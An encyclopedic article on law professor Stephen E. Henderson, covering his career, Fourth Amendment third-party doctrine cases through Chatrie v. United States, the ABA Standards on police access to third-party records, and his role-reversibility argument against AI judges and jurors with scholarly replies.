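# Stephen E. Henderson: career, privacy scholarship and views on AI in criminal justice

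## Career, and the privacy rule at its centre

Stephen E. Henderson is an American law professor who writes about criminal procedure (the rules for how police investigate crimes and how courts try them), privacy, and how new technology affects both. He holds the Judge Haskell A. Holloman Professorship of Law at the University of Oklahoma, according to the College of Law's *Faculty and Staff* page. Much of his work concerns when police may obtain the records that banks, phone companies and websites keep about their customers. He also addressed this question outside law reviews, as reporter for the American Bar Association's Criminal Justice Standards on Law Enforcement Access to Third Party Records (the ABA Standards), which the association approved in February 2012. A reporter drafts legal standards for the committee that debates and adopts them. Henderson's later articles, some written with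 the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, discuss artificial intelligence in criminal justice, including whether a machine should ever judge a human defendant.

Henderson started as an engineer. He took a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the University of California, Davis, in 1995, and according to UC Davis' *Portrait of Stephen Henderson* he won the College of Engineering's medal for the most outstanding graduate. At Yale Law School, where he graduated in 1999, he co-founded the Yale Law and Technology Society and worked as an articles editor on the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. He then clerked for Judge Jerry E. Smith of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, one of the regional federal courts just below the Supreme Court, and practised at two law firms, Vinson & Elkins and Fish & Richardson, mostly on intellectual property, criminal law and the places where they meet.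 Eight years of teaching at Widener University in Wilmington, Delaware, followed, then a visiting year at Chicago-Kent College of Law, and in 2011 the move to Oklahoma. The fullest account of these years is a speaker's profile, the Federalist Society's *Stephen Henderson*. (The society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, adds that a listing implies no tie beyond taking part in its events or publications.)

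Most of Henderson's public posts involve drafting. Besides his ABA work, he was co-reporter on computer crime for the Uniform Law Commission, which writes model statutes for states to adopt. He is also an elected member of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential restatements of the law. He co-edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Surveillance Law*. The Cato Institute's profile, *Stephen Henderson*, also lists committee service on forensics, drone flight, police body cameras and generative AI. According to the American Law Institute's profile, *Stephen E. Henderson*, he has published more than fifty pieces, including three textbooks, and has twice been voted Outstanding Professor at Oklahoma. The same profile traces his interest in quantum computing and "strong AI" to his engineering degree. In 2024 his former department at Davis gave him its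 Distinguished Alumni Award.

### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Judges first ask whether the police carried out a "search" at all. If they did not, the Amendment requires no justification from them. If they did, the search must be reasonable, which usually means that officers gathering evidence of a crime need a warrant. Emergencies are the main exception. To issue a warrant, a magistrate must find probable cause, roughly a fair probability that evidence of a crime will be found in the place to be searched, and the warrant must describe that place and the things sought.

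In early cases, police conducted a search when they trespassed on private property to get information. *Katz v. United States* (1967) added a second test. Police had recorded 18 minutes of a suspect's telephone calls, and the justices held that this was a search because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Courts have since used the test from Justice John Marshall Harlan's separate opinion. A search occurs when the government intrudes on something a person seeks to keep private and society is prepared to accept that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

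It is less clear how a judge should determine what society accepts. Justice Elena Kagan restated the formula in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court's latest ruling on phone location data, and acknowledged that judges rely more on historical "guideposts" than on fixed rules. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who reached the same result by different reasoning, said more bluntly that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people actually expect or the privacy they ought to expect.

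### Miller, Smith and the third-party doctrine

The Supreme Court also qualified its ruling in *Katz*, writing that what a person "knowingly exposes to the public" has no protection. It relied on that line nine years later in *United States v. Miller* (1976).

In January 1973, firefighters at a Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Two weeks later, Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to the presidents of two banks where Miller had accounts. A subpoena orders someone to produce documents and, unlike a warrant, doesn't need a judge's approval beforehand. A court clerk had issued these subpoenas blank, and the prosecutor's office had filled them in. Neither bank told Miller about them. One let an agent look through its microfilm and copied a deposit slip and one or two cheques. The other handed over all the cheques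 and deposit slips from nearly four months, along with two financial statements and three monthly statements.

The Fifth Circuit, where Henderson would clerk a generation later, ruled for Miller, but the Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the documents were the banks' business records of transactions to which the banks were parties, not Miller's private papers. He found no reasonable expectation of privacy even in the original cheques, because Miller had voluntarily given the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business. Powell reasoned that a depositor who reveals his affairs to another person takes the risk that the person will pass them to the government, even if he shared the information for a limited purpose and trusted the bank to keep it confidential.

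The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a federal law, required the banks to keep such records, but that made no difference either. Powell called the banks' failure to notify their customer a neglect "without legal consequences here, however unattractive it may be".

In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court extended the reasoning to telephones. The case arose from a robbery in Baltimore. The Court held, by five votes to three, that police do not carry out a search when they have a pen register installed, a device that records the numbers dialled from a line. Powell took no part. In the broadest sentence of his opinion, which heads Punch and Jurists' digest of the case, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody can legitimately expect privacy in what they choose to hand to a third party.

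Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, a person keeps no Fourth Amendment protection in information given to someone else, such as a bank or phone company. The agents in *Miller* had subpoenas, and Powell distinguished a California case in which a bank had given up a customer's statements on an informal oral request. But his reasoning also applies without a subpoena, because a customer with no Fourth Amendment interest in the records cannot object under that amendment to how the police got them.

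### One day of records

An imaginary office worker's ordinary day can illustrate the doctrine at full strength, as it stood after 1979. At nine she phones a psychiatrist's office, and at noon she travels there and pays by debit card. On the way back she orders a book online. In the evening she gives $25 to a political campaign, and before bed she phones a defence lawyer about her brother.

Her phone company has a record of the two numbers. Her bank has records of the payment, the donation and the name of the bookshop, and the bookshop has a record of the title. Her phone has also been sending out its location all day. In the case the Supreme Court decided in 2018, a suspect's phone generated an average of 101 location records a day, each accurate to an area between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. More than 500 million people have turned on Google's Location History, an optional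 service. It recorded a phone's location about every two minutes, or 720 times a day, often to within 20 metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

She has turned all of this over to a company, so the Fourth Amendment protects none of it. A detective could collect all of it without going to a judge, without suspecting her in particular, and without her ever finding out. If she had written the same facts in a diary and kept it at home, the detective would need a warrant to go in and read it. Under the doctrine, the detective can learn whom she called and when, but *Katz* still protects what she said on the calls.

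The records also reveal more together than apart. Government lawyers argued in *Chatrie* that one stop at a doctor's office does not in itself identify the reason for the visit. That is a fair point about the location log alone, but the nine o'clock call and the card payment make the reason easy to guess.

The Constitution sets only a minimum, and legislatures can demand more. Congress has done so for phone records. Under the Stored Communications Act, prosecutors who want a court order for certain records must offer specific facts to justify it. That standard is lower than probable cause, and it was the one at issue when the justices returned to the subject.

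### Carpenter: seven days of location

According to the UNC School of Government's case summary of *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police arrested four men over robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile shops in Detroit. One of them confessed, identified 15 accomplices and gave up some of their phone numbers. Prosecutors then used the Stored Communications Act to get Timothy Carpenter's cell-site records, the time-stamped entries a carrier makes whenever a phone connects to one of its masts. The records placed Carpenter near the robberies.

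Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority, held that the government had carried out a search. It usually needed a warrant based on probable cause, not just an order under the Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Takes Fourth Amendment Case about Cell Phone Location Data* (2018) explains. Roberts declined to apply the third-party doctrine to these records because they are far more revealing than dialled numbers or cheques, and because people do not share them in any ordinary sense, since hardly anyone can get by without a phone and phones produce them automatically.

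The Supreme Court deliberately kept the ruling narrow. It declined to extend *Smith* and *Miller* to cell-site records but overruled neither. Roberts held only that obtaining seven days of data was enough to count as a search, and he left open whether a shorter period would be. He also did not rule on requests for every device near a given place at a given time, and emergencies remained an exception to the warrant requirement.

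### Chatrie: two hours of location

The reserved questions arose again after a bank robbery. On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras suggested that he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were inside a boundary drawn on a map, in this case a circle with a radius of 150 metres. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. Officers picked nine of them and received two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle. They then picked three and got their names, including that of Okello Chatrie.

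The lower courts disagreed about whether there had been an unconstitutional search. The trial judge thought the warrant was plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on it in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit found that there had been no search. The full court then reheard the case and split seven to seven on that question.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the police had carried out a search. Kagan wrote for five justices, Gorsuch agreed with the outcome, and Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the central issue was whether a rule about days or months of data from a phone carrier also covers a few hours of data from a smartphone software company. Kagan concluded that it does, despite the shorter period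 and the different kind of company.

The government had asked that police be allowed to take a few hours of location data freely. Kagan replied that two hours can easily include a visit to an abortion clinic or a political rally, and that officers choose those two hours with hindsight from a complete log. She also questioned how such a limit would work, asking whether an officer limited to six hours could request the morning's data and then, separately, the afternoon's.

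The other argument was that Location History is optional, so its users choose to share. This is the stronger argument, since only about a third of Google accounts had the service on by the government's count, which Kagan thought too low. But Google repeatedly prompted people to enable it and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and the prompt did not say how often Google would record their location. Kagan then went well beyond the facts of the case, writing that nearly everything on a smartphone involves opting in to something and that people do not give up their privacy against the government "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

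Chatrie may gain nothing from the decision, because the Supreme Court left it to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step, and the good-faith question is also still open. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held the second and third steps invalid immediately. Google has kept Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for the data, which is why Alito called the procedure obsolete. But Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received such warrants, and Bomboy (2026), in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, reads the decision as generally requiring police to get a warrant for users' location data.

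It is much less clear how far the third-party doctrine still applies to other records. Gorsuch, who would drop the doctrine and treat a person's data as that person's property, asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial". Alito, who would keep the doctrine, argued that cards are about as hard to live without as phones and that a bank statement can be just as intimate, so he saw no reason to protect one and not the other. The majority gave no good answer. It distinguished *Miller* and *Smith* without overruling them, so lower courts have to follow them until the justices say otherwise. Police now need a warrant for the office worker's location log from Tuesday, but they can still get the card payment, the donation and the two phone numbers without one. Alito thought the same was true of online purchases and search histories.

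## Henderson's alternative to the third-party doctrine, and the ABA Standards

Henderson has written about the flaws of the third-party doctrine since the mid-2000s. He thinks police should need a warrant for some records, a weaker justification for others, and no justification for a few. He has never proposed requiring a warrant for every record. He wants legislatures to decide in advance how much protection each type of record gets, with judges enforcing a constitutional minimum. The ABA Standards provide a procedure for making those decisions.

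### The case against the doctrine

Powell's reasoning in *Miller* assumes that customers choose to tell the bank about their affairs. Henderson replies that people now have little choice. In *A Rose By Any Other Name* (2016), he quotes federal appeals judge Robin Rosenbaum, who wrote that anyone unwilling to live "off the grid" can hardly avoid giving companies the most personal information all the time. He also cites a sketch from the satirical newspaper The Onion in which Google lets people opt out of tracking by moving to a mountain village with no computers, banks or hospitals. The argument is weaker for records that people could easily avoid creating, so the ABA Standards treat necessity as a matter of degree.

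Henderson also rejects the idea that telling one company something amounts to telling everyone. He regards the records as his own papers even though a company holds them. The Supreme Court has never fully accepted that sharing information with one party ends all protection for it. Gray (2014), in *The ABA Standards for Criminal Justice*, points out that the caller in *Katz* had shared every word the police overheard with the person he called. *Katz* would be wrongly decided if sharing destroyed all protection.

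State law gives Henderson further support, because a state constitution can protect more than the federal one. He surveyed the law of all fifty states for a 2006 article. By 2015 New Jersey's highest court required a warrant for cell-site records, and Massachusetts's highest court required one for records covering more than six hours. Henderson expects a consensus to emerge from such decisions, as it did before the Supreme Court reversed its position on illegally obtained evidence and on the death penalty for juveniles. But the New Jersey and Massachusetts rulings concern location records, not bank records, and a state court's interpretation of its own constitution doesn't settle what the Fourth Amendment means.

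He also argues that old precedents should give way when technology changes what is at stake. A 1973 decision let police search whatever an arrested person was carrying, but in *Riley v. California* (2014) the Supreme Court refused to apply it to mobile phones. Henderson thought *Miller* and *Smith* should change for the same reason.

In 2015 the full Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, observed that easy access to records helps investigators clear innocent people as well as build cases against guilty ones. Henderson agrees, which is why he opposes requiring a warrant for all records.

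### The limited third-party doctrine

Henderson coined the phrase "limited third-party doctrine" in a 2005 article to describe the law as it stood, not the rule he wants. Under this narrower version of the doctrine, a person loses Fourth Amendment protection only for information provided for the third party's own use, and not for information that a company merely carries for someone else.

Under the limited doctrine, an email's content stays protected because the writer meant it for the recipient, and the provider only stores and delivers it. The Sixth Circuit reached the same result in 2010, when it required a warrant for emails held by a provider. The answer is less clear if the provider also reads the messages for its own purposes. Gray noted in 2014 that email services searched users' messages to choose advertisements, and the limited doctrine doesn't clearly settle whether that counts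 as the provider's use.

A cheque is an easier case because the customer gives it to the bank to act on. The record therefore has no protection, as in *Miller*. A caller's location also loses protection, because the phone company needs it to connect the call.

The Fifth Circuit used a slightly different test in 2013. It allowed police to get cell-site records without a warrant because the phone company had already created them for its own purposes. Henderson thinks his test describes *Smith* better, because the phone company in that case recorded the dialled numbers only because the police asked it to.

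In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court did not follow the limited doctrine for location information. Henderson had partly anticipated this in 2016, when he wrote that the Court had already balked at applying even the limited version, and he called that reluctance wise.

In a 2017 article, while *Carpenter* was pending, Henderson urged the justices to hold that the police had carried out a search and to let the lower courts decide what would make such a search reasonable. Roberts agreed that it was a search but went further than Henderson had asked, holding that police generally need a warrant. *Chatrie* came closer to Henderson's proposal, since the justices left the appeals court to decide whether the search was reasonable. But the police in that case had a warrant, so the open question is whether that warrant was adequate, not whether something less than a warrant would be enough.

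### How the ABA Standards work

Henderson spent six years as reporter, but the task force decided what went into his drafts, sometimes against his wishes. Freiwald's *Light in the Darkness* (2014) describes three years of drafting and two of revision, and recalls committee members complaining at a later symposium about provisions they had opposed. She thinks the Standards deserve more weight than an article by one or two scholars, because people with different views had to agree on them.

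The American Bar Association's *ABA Criminal Justice Standards on Law Enforcement Access to Third Party Records* (2012) are a nonbinding framework that legislatures, administrative agencies and, within limits, courts can use to write their own rules. Those rules may not provide less protection than the federal or state constitution requires.

A legislature using the framework starts with a type of information, such as phone location or library loans, and decides how private it is. It considers four factors:

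- whether people reasonably need to give the information to a company in order to take part in society or commerce, or whether sharing it benefits society, for example by supporting free speech;
- how personal it is, including whether disclosure would embarrass someone and whether people usually share it only with those close to them;
- whether anyone outside the company, other than the government, can see it and does;
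- whether existing law already restricts or allows access to it.

The answers place the information at one of four levels, and the level determines what police must show. Reasonable suspicion, the standard at the second level, is weaker than probable cause. Henderson thinks of probable cause as roughly 40 per cent confidence that police will find evidence and reasonable suspicion as 30 per cent, although the Supreme Court has refused to put a percentage on probable cause.

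| Privacy of the information | What police need | Notice to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Highly private | A court order based on probable cause | Yes, generally within 30 days |
| Moderately private | A court order based on reasonable suspicion or, if the legislature prefers, on a judge's finding or a prosecutor's certification that the record is relevant | Yes, generally within 30 days |
| Minimally private | A subpoena, based on a prosecutor's or agency's decision that the record is relevant | No |
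| Not private | Any legitimate law-enforcement purpose | No |

A record that mixes several types of information gets the protection due to the most private type. If a legislature rated payments to psychiatrists as highly private, police would need probable cause for the office worker's whole bank statement, even if they only wanted to know which bookshop she had used.

The framework is also flexible. In an emergency, an officer or prosecutor can get a record by asking for it. A court can delay notice if telling the person would endanger someone or wreck the investigation. A legislature can add requirements for the most private records. It can also lower the protection for a type of record if the normal rule would leave police "unable to solve or prevent an unacceptable amount" of crime. The standard example is hospital records of violent wounds, which most jurisdictions require hospitals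 to report even though medical files are otherwise very private. Some members of the task force opposed letting legislatures lower protection because they could use that power to undo the rest of the framework.

Henderson applied the factors to location, suggesting that a person's location at a single moment is not private, that up to 24 hours of it is moderately private, and that anything longer is highly private. He wouldn't insist on these thresholds, and lawmakers have chosen others. California, for example, enacted a warrant requirement in 2015 that applies to any period, however short.

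*Chatrie* has probably superseded part of Henderson's scheme. If obtaining two hours of phone location data is a search, and a search for evidence usually needs a warrant, a legislature can no longer safely let police obtain that much data on reasonable suspicion. Henderson had also considered Kagan's worry that an officer could split one long request into several short ones. He imagined an officer asking for a single moment of data every minute, and thought courts should punish that kind of abuse without giving up time limits altogether.

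### The High Country Bandits

Henderson's 2013 article *Real-time and historic location surveillance after United States v. Jones* describes how police caught Ronald Capito and Joel Glore, who carried their phones while robbing sixteen banks in four states. Investigators picked several of the more remote banks to limit the number of bystanders whose records they would collect. They used a court order to obtain records from the cell towers nearest those banks for the relevant times, a method known as a tower dump.

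The records covered 150,000 subscribers. A computer search found two phones that someone had used at every location. One was registered to Capito. The other was a prepaid phone, which a buyer can get without giving a real name, but Glore had supplied his name and date of birth.

Henderson calls this good police work, but it exposed the records of 149,998 phones unconnected to the robberies. If police ask for that many records with the owners identified, they can't meet a standard of reasonable suspicion, because the chance that any one phone belongs to a robber is tiny. Henderson compares it to detaining everyone within range of a tower. He doubts the request would even count as relevant without some sign that the robbers had used phones.

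The ABA Standards offer another way to obtain the records. A senior official who answers to voters, directly or through an elected official, certifies in writing that there is a reasonable possibility the records are relevant. The phone companies then hand over records that police can't link to anyone with reasonable effort. Police look for phones that appear at every robbery. To learn who owns a matching phone, they need the justification normally required for that type of information, which the match itself can provide. They destroy the remaining records after the investigation, trial and appeals. In this case, police would have found the same two men without learning who the other subscribers were.

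The protection depends on the records staying anonymous. Anonymity is plausible for records from a few rural towers at a few moments, but much less plausible for weeks of location data, which would show where each phone's owner sleeps. Google's procedure in *Chatrie* also began with anonymous data and ended with names. But the officers relied on the original warrant to choose whom to identify, while the ABA Standards would have required them to justify each identification separately.

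### Bulk data from a single crime

Matching works well for a string of robberies, but a single crime usually gives police nothing to match. Henderson disagrees with the law professor Jane Bambauer about these cases. In *Other People's Papers*, Bambauer argued that reformers would limit police to slow, expensive methods that are open to prejudice. She would let police obtain records without probable cause or reasonable suspicion when they start from a crime rather than a suspect. She thinks such searches leave officers less discretion over whom to pursue.

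Henderson tested her proposal on a case from Houston. In February 2015 a federal prosecutor sought an hour of records from seven phone companies for the towers serving one location, because a camera had filmed the perpetrator walking there with a phone to his ear. The magistrate judge thought an hour might yield several thousand numbers. He granted the order but limited it to ten minutes of records.

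Bambauer would allow the request, but she set no clear limit on its size. Henderson asked whether it would still be acceptable if it identified 150 phones, or 1.5 million. The closest he found to a standard was in a footnote, under which a request is too broad if it returns more data than investigators could follow up. That standard would let a large police force see more people's records than a small one, though the size of the force has nothing to do with privacy.

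Henderson himself would cautiously let police learn which phones were in use near a crime at a single moment. For an hour of data, he would require reasonable suspicion. The Houston prosecutor would therefore lose unless police could first narrow the list with anonymous data, for example by comparing it with a partial number plate, or unless the legislature had lowered the protection for such cases.

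Henderson is right that Bambauer needs to set a limit. But the ABA Standards don't settle the Houston request either, because they leave it to the legislature. Henderson concedes that it may be too early for a precise rule, which may also explain why Bambauer offered none.

Christopher Slobogin, another law professor, also wants different rules for investigations that start from a suspect and those that start from an event. The task force considered and rejected this, mainly because police and prosecutors thought it unworkable. A detective investigating a murder may suspect a spouse, then the wider family, then a rival gang, and it isn't clear when the investigation changes from one kind to the other. The distinction could also make it easier to get the records of a whole town than those of six named people, which would penalise police for narrowing their search.

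Andrew Ferguson, who writes on policing and big data, made a more worrying criticism in 2014. He argued that a tower dump shows police where innocent people were without any individual reason to suspect them, and that a relevance standard no longer restrains police when any large set of data might contain something useful. The National Security Agency had already used relevance to justify collecting phone records in bulk. Henderson answers that a federal appeals court and a federal privacy board both rejected that reading, but he admits he is not very confident anyone understands what relevance requires. That is a serious gap, because police need only show relevance to get minimally private records, and a legislature can choose the same standard for moderately private ones.

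### What the ABA Standards leave out

The ABA Standards don't apply to national security investigations, real-time surveillance, or records that a company hands over on its own initiative. They also exempt grand jury subpoenas and similar subpoenas from prosecutors in places that seldom use grand juries. A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide whether to charge someone with a serious crime, but in practice prosecutors run its investigations.

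This is a large exemption. Under federal law, a court will strike down a grand jury subpoena for irrelevance only if there is no reasonable possibility that it will produce relevant information. In 1987 an appeals court let a grand jury demand two years of records of every wire transfer over $1,000 from one Western Union office. The agents in *Miller* also used grand jury subpoenas, so the ABA Standards would not have protected the bank customer whose case created the doctrine.

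Henderson criticised this part of the text he had helped to draft. In a 2014 article, he and Andrew Taslitz, a scholar of criminal procedure, argued against completely exempting grand juries. They accepted that prosecutors might need easier access in some white-collar cases, where business records are often the main evidence. That is a good reason for a lower standard in those cases, but a weak reason to let prosecutors use grand juries to avoid the rules in other cases.

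Gray also objects to the exemption for national security. He thinks officials can now link almost any police work, including immigration checks and drug cases, to terrorism, so the exemption could leave little for the rule to cover.

He also doubts that legislatures will adopt the ABA Standards, because the text takes no position on what the Fourth Amendment requires. He argues that Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968 because *Katz* and another ruling left it little choice. Courts can't fill the gap, since their supervisory power covers the conduct of trials and lower courts but generally not police investigations. According to Gray, some of the drafters wanted to make a constitutional argument, but the ABA seems to have decided against one.

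Later events partly support him, because the biggest changes to the law on phone location have come from *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. But legislatures sometimes act without a court forcing them. After *Smith*, Congress required a court order for pen registers even though the Constitution didn't, and California passed its location law three years before *Carpenter*. Freiwald thought the ABA Standards would be useful to legislators in this situation. The Stored Communications Act doesn't mention location records, and she cites a judge who in 2014 reviewed about 87 opinions on the subject and found them "impossible to reconcile".

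Gray also objects to ranking information by how private it is, because he thinks it is dangerous for the government to decide which facts about people matter most. He adds that the ABA Standards define privacy as control over information but only create more paperwork for the police, without giving people any new way to exercise that control. He and Danielle Citron would regulate surveillance technologies according to how easily police could use them to watch everyone.

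Henderson quotes a practical defence of ranking from the commentary to the ABA Standards. Judges can treat everything inside a home as private because police usually need a warrant to search one. Applying the same rule to every company record would cripple investigations, so someone has to decide which records matter more. Gray and Citron make such judgements too. They would require a warrant for drones but only administrative review, with court oversight, for systems that combine data from many sources.

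## The argument against AI judges and jurors

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Henderson imagine that by 2049 machines judge cases more accurately and consistently than people do. They ask whether anything would still be wrong with letting machines decide cases.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want an objection to AI judges that would hold even against a machine that made no mistakes. Most objections fail this test because they depend on machine error. A common one is that people should stay involved because human intuition catches misreadings, some of them disastrous, that a machine would miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this is a good reason today but expect it to weaken as the technology improves.

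The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks only the quality of the decisions matters. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) summarises the test he proposed in 2019. A panel of expert lawyers compares a machine's written judgments with those of human judges, and if the machine's are at least as persuasive, it may in principle replace the judges. For Volokh, a judge's oath and sense of responsibility matter only because they lead to good results. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that human judgment also has intrinsic value, even if it improves no verdict.

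### Role-reversibility

Their argument has four steps:

1. In a democracy people govern themselves, so they must impose on themselves both the rules and the application of those rules to particular cases.
2. People impose the application of a rule on themselves only if the one who judges could have been the one judged, and the reverse.
3. A machine that can't be a defendant could never have been the one judged.
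4. When such a machine judges a person, therefore, self-government loses something, however accurate the verdict.

The authors call the condition in the second step role-reversibility. It is met when a judge can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of god", even if the two are unlikely ever to swap places.

Under this argument, a society could still reasonably accept AI judges and jurors if it decided that convicting far fewer innocent people was worth the loss. The four steps do not establish how large the reduction in wrongful convictions would have to be.

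Applying the condition to different kinds of judge makes it clearer:

| Who judges | Could the judge have been the defendant? | Could the defendant have been the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| An absolute monarch | No, the monarch is above the law | No |
| A member of a ruling caste, judging a lower one | No, lower castes never judge the ruling one | No |
| A professional judge in a democracy | Yes | In principle, after legal training and an appointment |
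| A juror | Yes | Yes, for most adult citizens |
| A machine that nobody can prosecute | No | Only if people also serve as judges |
| A robot that can stand trial | Yes | Only if people also serve as judges |

The caste is the most useful comparison. Even if its judges were scrupulous and always reached the right verdict, most people would still object, which suggests that they care about more than accuracy. But a caste system also ranks some people above others, and that alone could explain the objection. A machine judge need not raise any group above the rest, so the comparison supports the argument less than it first seems to.

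The last row shows that the authors don't think humans are special as such. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. But under the second half of the condition, robots could join human judges but couldn't replace them all. If robots held every judgeship, a human defendant could never have been the judge, even if robots regularly stood trial themselves.

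The argument also depends on what counts as being a defendant. A law allowing prosecutors to charge software with crimes would not by itself qualify a robot to judge, because the authors require a judge to be susceptible to the impact of decisions. Punishment would have to matter to the robot, and whether it ever could depends partly on machine consciousness, which Henderson discusses elsewhere.

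### Why the jury is the clearest case

A professional judge passes the test, but less clearly than a juror, because few defendants could realistically have become judges. Jurors come from the general population, serve only temporarily, and could later be defendants themselves.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that jurors respond to the task of judging "as humans, not as officials". Their argument doesn't depend on jurors having a better sense of right and wrong than judges, though they think that's possible. They think a jury trial is worth having even if a judge would have reached the same verdict, because fellow citizens have faced what being judged does to a person. They offer this as one of the best reasons to keep juries and as an explanation of some of the institution's main features, but they don't claim in any strong sense that it is why juries first arose.

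Real juries fit the ideal imperfectly. US federal law bars non-citizens and many people with felony convictions from juries, though both groups can be defendants. A company can also be a defendant but never a juror. The authors could accept the first two examples as criticisms of American jury rules. The company example is harder for them, since few people think a company's trial is less legitimate because no company sits on the jury. They could reply that a company acts through people, who can serve.

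### Could people make the rules and machines apply them?

One objection is that self-government requires only that people write the laws. If elected legislators define burglary and set the penalties, a machine that applies the definition merely carries out the public's decision.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson reply that applying a law is also part of governing, and that "we are collectively responsible for judgment". They argue that a convicted person should be able to say both that the public chose the rule and that the process of judging is "one that we exercise ourselves". If a machine decides the case, the person can say only that the public chose the rule.

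This reply is good where applying the rule takes judgment, but much weaker where the rule leaves nothing to decide. For example, a jury may have to decide whether a frightened homeowner used reasonable force, because the legislature didn't settle that question by writing the word "reasonable" into the law.

One objection is that the argument would also condemn harmless automation. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, describes an English online service for money claims. When a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and either side can ask a judge to reconsider. The algorithm fails the test because it can't owe money.

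The complaint fails because the authors claim only that something is lost. With an instalment plan, the loss is tiny and the time saved easily outweighs it, which isn't true of a murder trial. But if the size of the loss varies this much, a court can't use role-reversibility alone to decide which decisions to keep for people, and the authors need to explain why it matters more in some cases than in others.

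### Pasquale's support and Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection

Frank Pasquale, who writes on law and technology, praised the article in a May 2019 review for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend new work. He places the article in a long tradition of valuing fair procedure for its own sake. One of his examples is *Morgan v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that whoever hears a case must also decide it. He thinks people should not be reduced to gathering data for a machine that decides.

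Pasquale gives feeling more weight than it has in the four steps. He wants litigants to plead their case to someone who can grasp "on a visceral level" the boredom and violence of prison, or the need that follows a loss of benefits. A robot might look remorseful on its way to jail, but he regards that as a simulation because he thinks human emotion depends on having a body. If he is right, robots may never qualify, a question Brennan-Marquez and Henderson leave open. His view also raises the question of whether human judges qualify, since many have no experience of poverty or prison. He is more hostile to building AI judges than Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are, and asks why anyone should keep trying.

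His review also quotes the authors' claim that role-reversibility helps "decision-makers to take the process seriously". This is a problem for their argument because the benefit is instrumental, and a machine might not need that help.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises this kind of objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that democracy requires role-reversibility when the judges are human. But he thinks role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. More broadly, he argues that a new technology can separate a procedure from the purpose it used to serve, so people assessing the technology should examine the two independently.

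Magistrates who are exempt from parking fines, for example, might set harsh ones because they will never pay them, and removing the exemption would restrain them. A machine doesn't park and has no interest in sparing itself while burdening others, so making it liable for fines would achieve nothing. If the purpose of role-reversibility was to restrain judges in this way, a machine judge doesn't need it.

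Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that restraint was never the main purpose. They say that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it makes decisions no more accurate. In their view, it is part of what self-government means, so a machine can't provide self-government without it. The dispute depends on whether self-government requires citizens to do the judging or only to control how it is done. Ebrahimi Afrouzi can say that citizens still govern themselves if they can inspect a machine's decisions, appeal against them and vote to switch it off. His objection is serious because the four steps rely on the more demanding view without defending it.

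Tasioulas gives some independent support for intrinsic value. He imagines a litigant who loses and thinks the decision badly wrong, but still values the fact that a judge considered the law and took responsibility for the result. Better verdicts can't explain why the litigant values this. Tasioulas explains it by answerability, meaning the judge's ability to stand behind a decision, and reciprocity, meaning that officials and citizens guide themselves by the same law and recognise each other as reasoning agents. But neither requires the judge and the litigant to be able to change places. Like Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, he accepts that gains in accuracy could outweigh the loss.

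In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi cites the 2019 article as expressing an intuition he shares, that machines shouldn't replace judges even if their decisions were indistinguishable from human ones. He defends it differently, by imagining a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. The monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain words tend to follow certain other words, which gives him no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every AI judge would have this defect, because its decisions would rest on correlations, not legal reasons.

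Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is about how machines reach decisions, while role-reversibility concerns what can happen to them afterwards. A robot that could go to prison but decided cases by correlation would meet Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's requirement and fail Ebrahimi Afrouzi's. A machine that decided on legal reasons but had nothing to lose would meet his requirement and fail theirs. His argument also depends on a prediction about all future AI, a weakness that theirs avoids.

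### Mercy

On 22 December 2023, the day Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection appeared, the same journal's online edition published a second joint essay, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, by Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023). They argue that role-reversibility makes it easier to show mercy, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". They connect the idea to ancient writing on justice by Anaximander, Aristotle and Seneca.

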